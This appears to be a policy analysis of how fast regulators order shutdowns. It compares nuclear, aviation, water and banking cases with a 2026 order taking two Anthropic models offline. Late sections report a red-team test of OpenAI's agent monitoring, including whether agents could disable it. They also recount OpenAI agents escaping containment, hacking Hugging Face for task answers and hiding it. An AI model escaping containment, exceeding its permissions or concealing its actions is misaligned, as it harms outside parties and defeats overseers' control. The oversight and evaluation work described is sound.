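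There was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. By Anthropic's account, the June fault would score low on the first measure, but a regulator would need its own testers to check a developer's score.

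### Use of the models, not training

The order restricted access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. Customers could still use the company's older models, and American employees could legally keep working with the two restricted ones. The ban on access by foreign employees could still have slowed research, and Rozenshtein noted that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault.

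Cutting off access makes sense when outsiders might misuse a model, but it does much less about a model that causes harm inside the company that built it. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. The company also warned investors in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, could introduce weaknesses into future models. The June letter would have allowed all of that work to continue as long as Americans were doing it.

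## What separated the quick orders from the slow ones

Regulators made nine decisions about stopping an operation in these cases. In seven, they ordered a stop within 11 days of receiving strong evidence of danger. In the other two, the operation continued for three or four months.

| Case | Days | Evidence | What stopping affected | Who had already acted | Operator or maker visibly at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
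| Two Anthropic models, 2026 | 1 | A jailbreak Amazon had demonstrated | Both models, for all users | Nobody | Disputed |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | 1 | A hole in an aircraft | 171 aircraft | No other regulator | Somebody was, but nobody knew who |
| 737 MAX after the second crash, 2019 | 3 | Two similar crashes | 74 US aircraft | Most other major regulators | Unclear |
| Five reactors with miscalculated pipes, 1979 | 5 | An error in stress calculations | Five reactors, two already shut | One licensee, voluntarily | No, a contractor was |
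| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | 6 | Cars seen in a closed work zone | Freeway rides in California | Nobody | Yes |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | 7 | Witnesses to sleeping operators | One running reactor | Nobody | Yes |
| Cruise, 2023 | 11 | Video of a car dragging a pedestrian | The driverless service | Nobody | Yes |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–02 | 92, with no order | Cracks inferred from similar reactors | One reactor | Licensees of 11 other high-risk reactors, by inspecting or agreeing to | Not yet |
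| 737 MAX after the first crash, 2018–19 | 126 | A crash and a known software fault | The US share of about 240 aircraft | Nobody | Unclear |

Each count starts on the day the regulator had evidence that it or its senior staff treated as serious enough to justify a shutdown. For the Anthropic models that was the day of Amazon's warning, and for Peach Bottom the day of the tip. In 1979 it was the day a licensee explained the calculation error to the NRC. The counts for the MAX 9, the second 737 MAX crash and Waymo start with the accident or incident. The Cruise count starts when the DMV received the full video. The Davis-Besse count runs from 16 November 2001, when the head of the NRC's reactor office sent up the draft order, to the day FirstEnergy closed the reactor. The longest count starts with the FAA's emergency directive of 7 November 2018.

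The count could reasonably start on other days. Starting from the crash would double the Cruise figure to 22 days, and starting from the FAA's December risk estimate would cut 126 days to 100. Earlier starting days would change two other cases more, making both regulators look slow. The NRC had most of its evidence against Peach Bottom's managers by the summer of 1986, and Waymo's cars had driven into work zones 177 days before the freeway ban, although Waymo kept passengers off the freeways for part of that time.

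Regulators issued the quick orders in response to new events, such as a tip, a crash or a video. Officials could point to the event when asked why the order could not wait. The Davis-Besse staff had no such event to justify their deadline.

### Four explanations

The size of the economic cost did not decide how quickly regulators acted. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within a day in 2024 but took three days to ground 74 in 2019. The NRC closed several reactors for weeks in 1979 but hesitated over 47 days of lost operation at one reactor, Davis-Besse.

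Total cost may be the wrong measure, because officials feel only the part that reaches them as complaints, lawsuits and calls from politicians. They probably felt little of this pressure in Anthropic's case and more in FirstEnergy's. This explanation fits better, but it is hard to test because nobody records how much pressure an official feels. It also does not easily explain Peach Bottom, where the NRC had dealt with the company's top managers for months and still closed the plant in a week.

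The kind of evidence officials had fits the timing more closely. In both slow decisions they relied on an estimate of how likely an accident was, while most of the quick orders followed something people had seen or filmed, such as a hole in an aircraft, which is harder to dispute than a probability. In 1979, however, nobody had seen a pipe fail. Engineers had calculated stresses above a fixed limit, so officials could act because the plants no longer met a requirement, without judging how likely an earthquake was. The first 737 MAX decision also fits this explanation poorly, since 189 people had already died and the FAA knew that the software had pushed the nose down. The agency still relied on an estimate of the probability of another accident, which assumed that pilots would nearly always cope the next time.

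Regulators seem to act faster when the operator is visibly at fault. Peach Bottom's managers and Cruise had both lost the regulator's trust, so neither could easily delay an order by promising precautions. In 2001, by contrast, the NRC did not yet know that FirstEnergy had misled it. But the NRC closed five reactors in 1979 over a contractor's mistake, and the FAA grounded the MAX 9 before anyone knew who had left the panel loose. Misconduct does not guarantee speed either, and the NRC was slow to respond to Peach Bottom's napping guards in 2007.

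A smaller step can help regulators act quickly, but it can also take the place of a shutdown. The freeway ban on Waymo was easier to justify than a full suspension. In both slow decisions, officials took a smaller step that let the dangerous activity continue. The FAA issued a directive on the 737 MAX, and the NRC accepted compensatory measures at Davis-Besse. At Peach Bottom, smaller steps had already failed, so the NRC had less reason to try another. The MAX 9 doesn't fit this pattern, because the FAA grounded it quickly even though it could have given airlines a few weeks to inspect the panels while the aircraft kept flying.

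These nine decisions can't settle which explanation is right, because only two were slow and both involved an uncertain estimate and a promised repair. Either could have caused the delay. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also responded slowly in Flint, Michigan, but it had solid measurements there, which helps to separate the two explanations.

### Flint's water, 2015

In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. Managers appointed by the governor to repair the city's finances made the switch to save money. Detroit's water contained an additive that coated the pipes. Flint added nothing equivalent, so lead from the pipes began to enter the drinking water of nearly 100,000 people.

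The Safe Drinking Water Act lets the EPA issue an emergency order if contamination may pose an imminent and substantial danger to health and state and local authorities have not acted to protect people. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016) concluded that by June 2015 the agency's regional office had enough information to meet both conditions. The office had seen lead results from Flint high enough to require treatment against corrosion. The state had claimed in February that the city was treating its water this way, but admitted in April that it was not. The office also knew of at least four homes with lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which utilities must take action. One of its managers described the danger in an interim report on 24 June. The EPA issued its order on 21 January 2016, 211 days later.

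The regional office held back because it believed it could not legally issue an order while the state was acting. Under the EPA's own 1991 guidance, it could do so if the state's action was too slow or too weak. In September 2015 the agency's enforcement office in Washington recommended an order, but the region still declined. An order would also have been unusual, since the inspector general found that the vast majority of earlier ones concerned Wyoming and Indian country, where the EPA runs the drinking water programme itself.

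The region also spent months waiting for legal advice. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) describes a meeting in July 2015 at which the EPA and the state disagreed about whether Flint had to treat its water for corrosion. The region agreed to ask headquarters for an opinion but did not formally do so until 30 September. In November, headquarters sent a general memo about large water systems, which was of little use in Flint.

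Gina McCarthy, who headed the EPA, said Michigan officials had "slow-walked" the agency's advice, Michigan Public (2016) reported. She also said the EPA had done what the law required, though she conceded it could have done more, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. But when a state ignores advice while people drink contaminated water, the EPA has a reason to use its emergency power.

The 211 days overstate what an earlier order would have gained, because Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015. An order in June might have brought the return forward by three or four months. Those months mattered because the benchmark lead reading in the city's tests had risen from 6 parts per billion in January to 11 in July. The corrosion had also damaged the pipes, and lead stayed above the federal action level until late 2016.

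Economic pressure helped create the hazard, because the city changed its water to save money. It also weakened oversight, since Michigan was short of resources and by 2010 had stopped carrying out ten federal drinking water requirements, with the region's approval. An emergency order could have required the city and state to supply other water, study the contamination or start treatment, but it would not have closed a business. The inspector general attributed the lack of an order to a misunderstanding of the law, so a regulator can hesitate for seven months even without a licensee's losses to worry about. Delay alone is therefore weaker evidence of economic pressure at Davis-Besse or the FAA.

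Flint also counts against two of the other explanations, because the EPA waited even though it had measurements of lead in people's homes and the state had visibly given it false information. Officials believed that someone else was already arranging a remedy, as officials did in the Davis-Besse case and the first 737 MAX decision.

### The decisions nobody investigates

Most of what is known about the slow decisions comes from inquiries held after something went wrong. Suppose regulators choose to wait in 100 cases, each with a 2% chance of an accident that a shutdown would have prevented. About two end in an accident and an inquiry, and the other 98 leave little record. Reading only the inquiries would therefore give the false impression that waiting always fails. The regulators may still have been wrong to wait, because a 2% risk is four times the level that justified closing the invented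 reactor.

Needless orders also tend to escape scrutiny. Once an operation reopens, the licensee has less reason to keep contesting the order, and the regulator has no reason to publicize a mistake. The lawsuit over the June 2026 order, for example, ended when access returned. In banking, an inspector general must review how regulators supervised a failed bank if the failure caused a material loss to the federal deposit insurance fund, but that requirement does not cover a bank that regulators restrained needlessly.

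The comparison of nine decisions also leaves out quiet successes, in which an operator stopped after a private telephone call. Dan Stipano, a lawyer at one of the federal bank regulators, estimated that 95% of the corrections it wanted happened without a formal order, according to InvestmentNews' *Biggest bounced check ever as bank failures cost U.S. $88B*. "You don't see scalps on the wall," he said. In the same article, Viral Acharya, a finance professor at New York University, pointed out that informal methods also prevent the public from seeing when regulators do a poor job.

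Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying banks. Regulators collect figures from every bank each quarter, so researchers can count the troubled banks that survived as well as those that failed.

### Trigger rules for failing banks

Forbearance is temporary relief from a requirement that a bank has failed to meet. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with the banks informally. In about half the cases, their efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. The other half suggest that patience sometimes works, but a regulator can't easily tell beforehand which banks will recover. Forbearance can also make the eventual loss larger, because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank keep the gains from risky bets while the insurance fund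 bears most of the losses.

Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of rules that require regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the fund lose anything. The eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions* sets the levels in force in June 2026 for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The law in govinfo's *Banks and Banking* sets most of the consequences of falling below them.

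| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some types of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
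| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk-weighting makes riskier loans count for more, while the leverage ratio counts all assets equally. The regulation also sets two narrower capital ratios, and a bank that falls short on any of the four is undercapitalised.

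If a bank with $100 million of assets and $5 million of tangible equity loses $3.1 million on bad loans, its equity falls to $1.9 million, or 1.96% of its remaining $96.9 million of assets, and the 90-day period begins. The bank still owns more than it owes, so in theory regulators can close it without loss to the deposit insurance fund. They can keep it open past 90 days only if its main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, agree and document why another course would be better. The NRC staff, by contrast, did not promptly document their reasons for waiting at Davis-Besse.

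The financial crisis was the first severe test of the rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without first entering those categories. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the rules seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hurried sales of a failed bank's loans explain some of the loss, but a bank whose failure costs more than a quarter of its assets had probably lost its capital long before its accounts showed it.

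By a rough count, the rules raised few obvious false alarms. Only 30 of the 569 banks, about 5%, were clearly healthy again by the end of the period, and some of those may have recovered because the rules forced them to raise capital. The missed hazards were more serious. Of the 295 banks that failed, 25 never triggered the rules, and many others triggered them too late to save the fund from a large loss.

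Earlier research had anticipated this problem. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found in 1996 that low capital was likely to trigger action only after examiners knew about a bank's problems. David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King, looking back at 1984 to 1989, found that the rules would not have classed most banks at serious risk of failure as undercapitalised. The 2011 audit, which cites both studies, also found that regulators knew about problems before they acted. They had put more than 80% of 252 failed banks on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But about 28% of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had received no enforcement action until their last 90 days.

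An earlier trigger would bring more false alarms. GAO built a model that used capital, earnings, bad loans and other warning signs. In early 2008 it gave the banks that would later fail without triggering the rules an average 20% chance of failing within a year, against about 3% for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but if the estimates were right, four in five banks with a 20% risk would have lasted the year without intervention. Ordering a bank to hold more capital at that level of risk may be sensible, but closing it probably isn't.

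The trigger rules helped with economic and political pressure. Federal regulators told GAO that the rules made it easier for state officials to close banks "in the face of significant pressure to forbear". FDIC officials thought that banks held extra capital to stay above the thresholds. A study of banks that fell below the thresholds would miss that benefit, so the rules may have worked better than the losses suggest.

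### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong trigger

California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, and New York's closed Signature Bank two days later. The FDIC estimated that the two failures cost its deposit insurance fund about $22.5 billion. The capital rules had not forced regulators to act, because both banks' capital looked strong. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a main capital ratio of 12%, above the average for its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The danger came from large uninsured deposits, which customers could withdraw quickly, and from long-term securities that had lost value as interest rates rose.

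Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve had been raising concerns since 2018 about how Silicon Valley Bank managed its cash and risks. Its San Francisco branch downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began an enforcement action that summer, but had not finished it when the bank failed, as ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about the ones they identified. Supervisors "continued to accumulate evidence of widespread weaknesses" while putting off stronger action, according to a passage from the review quoted in Bank Director's *Expect Examiner Escalation*. At Signature, the FDIC issued an enforcement action only the day before the bank failed, although some of its recommendations had been unresolved since 2018.

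GAO partly blamed the Federal Reserve's procedures. The procedures included the number of unresolved concerns as a factor for examiners to consider, for example, but didn't specify how many should lead to stronger action. Federal Reserve officials replied that examiners needed discretion to deal with each bank's circumstances and with new risks. That is a fair argument against relying on fixed rules alone, but the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had that discretion and still acted too late.

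In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. They considered the idea but did not adopt it. The Federal Reserve also proposed early-intervention rules for large bank holding companies in 2012 but never finished them. In March 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring noncapital triggers. FDIC officials thought these would cost little to introduce and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but warned that the signs that preceded the last crisis might not precede the next one. The record of the capital rules supports that warning, since a regulator can follow a trigger rule exactly and still miss a danger that the rule does not measure. A sensible design would use several triggers for modest early steps and leave officials free to act even when none has been met.

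### Written criteria and recorded dissent

Written criteria for emergency orders leave more to judgment than a trigger rule does. After Flint, the EPA Office of Inspector General recommended checklists and examples to help officials recognise when to consider an order. But the 1991 guidance already contained the answer to the legal question that the regional office got wrong. Guidance does little to help officials who rarely use a power and do not know what the guidance allows, so the inspector general also recommended training. The NRC closed Peach Bottom in a week without any shutdown criteria.

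The FDIC adopted a more promising rule in August 2023. If a serious concern about a bank recurs or remains uncorrected by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider an enforcement action and justify in writing any decision against one. The rule would have made examiners consider acting against Signature as early as 2019, though GAO thought it unclear whether they would have acted. The FDIC then planned to go further and expect examiners to escalate such cases.

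There is less evidence that recorded dissent led to quicker orders. The dissenters at Davis-Besse never filed the formal objection available to them. A record of dissent might have helped the FAA engineers who wanted to ground the 737 MAX in March 2019. In Flint, however, a regional manager had put a warning in writing by June 2015, and it later became public. But the head of the regional office told the EPA Office of Inspector General that nobody had conveyed how serious the problem was.

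A written warning is therefore of limited use unless it reaches someone with the power to issue an order. On the day of the Flint order, the EPA introduced a policy asking its leaders to encourage staff to report serious public health threats to their superiors. In November 2024, GAO found that the FDIC, unlike other regulators, had no formal process to ensure that managers consulted the examiners of large banks before deciding whether to escalate. Requiring a senior official to answer each warning in writing by a set date would go further than either agency's practice and make it harder to put off a decision while waiting for someone else to fix the problem.

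## Whether an AI regulator would act in time

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to take two Anthropic models offline. Six months later, the United States still had no law written to let an official do that. The European Union has one. Several American proposals would go further and let the government stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. The June order left Anthropic free to keep training models.

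### Who could stop a frontier developer

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. *Article 93* of the Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

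Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets stricter conditions for asking a provider to reduce a model's risk than for asking it to withdraw the model. The Commission may request risk reduction only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a risk to the EU as a whole. A request for withdrawal must meet only the general requirement that the step be necessary and appropriate. An official might therefore find it easier to justify a withdrawal on paper than a better safeguard, though a court would probably ask why the safeguard was not enough.

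The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. FirstEnergy similarly avoided an order at Davis-Besse by offering compensatory measures. Binding commitments would improve on that deal, since the NRC learned three days after accepting it that the "dedicated operator" would have other duties. Officials would still have to judge whether the commitments made the model safe enough.

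Providers also have the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product checks, according to the copy of the Act's preamble on Springlex, an unofficial database. That regulation ordinarily gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before authorities impose a measure, but in an emergency they can act first and hear the company afterwards. If the Commission used Article 93 this way, it would work much like a summary shutdown order. Only the Commission can issue such an order, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, so an alarmed national regulator would have to persuade the Commission to act.

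The Commission's power to withdraw a model applies to the European market. It is much less clear that the Commission could use it to stop a training run in California or a company's internal use of an unreleased model there.

In 2025, California and New York enacted laws on frontier models that rely on published safety plans, reports of serious incidents and civil penalties. Neither law lets an official order a model offline or halt a training run before a hearing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can immediately stop a fleet of driverless cars, but no official in the state has comparable power over the companies that build frontier models there.

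The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, a company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment and perhaps political trouble, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop the company.

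In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

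A compulsory wait would, at first, make an official's hesitation less dangerous. At Davis-Besse, the reactor kept running while the NRC deliberated. Under Amodei's rule, the new model would be barred from that work during the wait, so indecision would cost the company money instead of adding danger. This advantage would disappear on the last day of the wait, when the company could go ahead unless someone had decided to stop it.

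Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law. According to their summary, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition would be hard to apply, because a model can beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one, and someone would have to decide how many domains are enough.

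| Power | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop training? | Could it stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Not expressly | Yes, in the EU |
| Export rules, as used in June | In force, but no court has ruled on this use | No | Only for foreign users, though in practice it stopped everyone |
| California and New York laws | Enacted | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No |
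| Amodei's proposals | Not law | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not law | Yes | Yes |

The two proposals that cover training come from people with very different interests. Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", while Sanders and Casar would impose one. Dave Karpf, writing in Tech Policy Press, asked whether the industry should be trusted to set its own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. Limiting the pace of development could help a leading company keep its lead, so the details deserve close examination, but the rule might still be a good one.

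### What a stop would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

Suppose the companies had already spent all of that money, it cost them 5% a year, and an order idled everything they had bought. The cost would be $150 billion a year, or about $410 million a day. Over 47 days that comes to about $19 billion, more than 700 times the estimated $26 million cost of replacing Davis-Besse's electricity for the same period. A real order would cost far less, because most of the money remains unspent, data centres can run older models, and an order against one company would leave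 its competitors' machines running. But an industry lobbyist could still quote the larger figure without making anything up.

Anthropic's flotation in November added a second economic cost to a shutdown order. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It had told investors that it might one day compete for $30 trillion of revenue, according to Karpf. A shutdown order, which before the flotation would have hurt a fairly small group of investors, would now lower a public share price within minutes, and news outlets would report the loss before the official who signed the order had explained it.

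Falls in share prices exaggerate the harm of a shutdown, however. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price and fell below the offer price within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* in Fortune. That is a drop of at least 14.5%, or more than $250 billion, although no regulator had ordered anything. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price. An official who treated a fall of that size as the harm a shutdown does to society would be mistaking a change in investors' expectations for actual damage.

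The rest of the sector was also volatile. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

### How the pressure could reach an official

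A company can complain directly to its regulator, as FirstEnergy's president did to the NRC. Investors and lenders are more likely to reach a regulator through the White House, the Treasury or Congress, where falling markets get attention. The Reuters account shows that investors already watch politics for signs of limits on AI, but no published document shows that an official has held back an order because of share prices.

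There is better evidence of a general preference for letting AI development continue. Trump announced the September accord with the heads of the leading companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Officials may sincerely think this is the safest course, but a subordinate considering an order against one of those companies would know which decision they prefer. Trump's 2025 order telling the NRC to weigh the economic benefits of nuclear power could have a similar effect on reactor inspectors.

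Commercial pressure also acts on the companies before any regulator is involved. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the industry's most valuable newcomer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race driven by "commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf agreed with that much. Many nuclear and banking problems end with a voluntary shutdown rather than an order, but an AI developer that believes its rivals will not stop has less reason to volunteer one.

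Rivalry between countries can make an official more or less willing to act against an AI model. Stopping an American developer might let a Chinese one catch up, and even Amodei, who wants to slow down, argues against a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But rivalry also helped produce the June order, because officials worried that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Rivalry therefore seems to favour orders that keep a model away from foreigners and discourage orders that halt its development. In aviation, international pressure favoured grounding the 737 MAX, because each country that grounded it made the FAA's position harder to defend. If Europe withdrew an AI model, Washington might follow, or it might treat the decision as an attack on an American company.

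Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing to stop together. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to the same emergency, but it wouldn't let either verify that the other's developers had stopped.

### What the regulator would see

The best outside evidence about what happens inside frontier developers comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Companies give METR access voluntarily, and it cannot force them to hand over documents or stop any activity.

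METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In the first, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because other tests, and the lack of any public report to the contrary, suggested that the model could not do such work.

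The August report covered more capable models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again judged the catastrophic risk low. It also thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

Anthropic had told METR more than it told the public. In its published report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this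 on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Nothing in this sequence resembles FirstEnergy's false statements, because Anthropic showed METR the more worrying version and 1.97 is less than two. But someone who read only the published report would have been more reassured than the company was, and no regulator had to act when the company met its own threshold. The episode also shows a weakness of trigger rules, since a rule set at a factor of two would have depended on an estimate too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

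METR then tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By comparison, Peach Bottom's two nuclear reactors had three full-time resident inspectors by 1988.

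The assessment used an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If that is right, an official would face a hazard that helps accelerate its own growth in a way that the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse did not.

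Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it was protecting confidential details that might help competitors move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But a regulator reading the public version would have to take METR's word for the most important part.

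The position resembles the one at Davis-Besse, where the NRC depended on FirstEnergy's figures and inspection records. METR had deeper access than the NRC staff had to the reactor head, but the NRC was a government agency, and the Justice Department could prosecute people who lied to it. The European Commission has part of that authority, because Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request documents and information from a provider. It could in principle ask for the private version of a risk report, whereas American officials have no equivalent law.

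Evaluators can also be wrong about a company they know well. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also accepted the February conclusion because of the model's limited capabilities. That reason stops applying as models improve, so a regulator that relies on it has to reassess each new model.

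A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks at OpenAI in July and August testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable it. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the company has since extended its monitoring. The outside testing succeeded, but it also showed that a leading developer had been relying on a safety system with gaps its own staff had missed.

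Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise earlier that year and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it was against their instructions. This incident had an outside victim, but if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, a regulator might have had to rely on the company to report it.

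Both companies have since agreed to longer-term access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November, under which it can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These assessors are more like the General Electric engineers whom the licensee had invited into Peach Bottom than like the NRC's resident inspectors. The engineers helped the NRC by telephoning it when the managers did nothing. An AI assessor could do the same only if the terms of access allowed it, and the call would accomplish more if the agency had the power to issue an order.

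### Three, 47 and 180 days of delay

AI developers keep producing more capable models while a regulator deliberates, whereas a reactor stays the same size. METR's best-known measure of this growth in capability is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

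METR's plot has shown this length doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every 120 days, then after *t* days it is:

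*H* × 2^(*t*/120)

The table applies this to a model with an eight-hour horizon, using delays of 3, 47 and 180 days. The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, Davis-Besse ran 47 days past the NRC's deadline, and about 180 days passed between Waymo's first incidents in construction zones and the freeway ban.

| Delay | Growth, if the horizon doubles every 120 days | Eight hours becomes | Eight hours becomes, if it doubles every 60 days |
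|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.7% | 8 hours 8 minutes | 8 hours 17 minutes |
| 47 days | 31% | 10.5 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 180 days | 183% | 22.6 hours | 64 hours |

The last column is a pessimistic case. It assumes that the doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress carries over fully to the time horizon, although METR measured the two differently and the four-month figure may already include some of the speed-up.

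A three-day delay makes almost no difference on this measure, even in the pessimistic case. But METR generally needs one to two weeks to run an evaluation, so an official who had to decide in three days would be working from older results. A 180-day delay matters more, because by then the official would be dealing with a substantially different generation of models from the one that caused the alarm.

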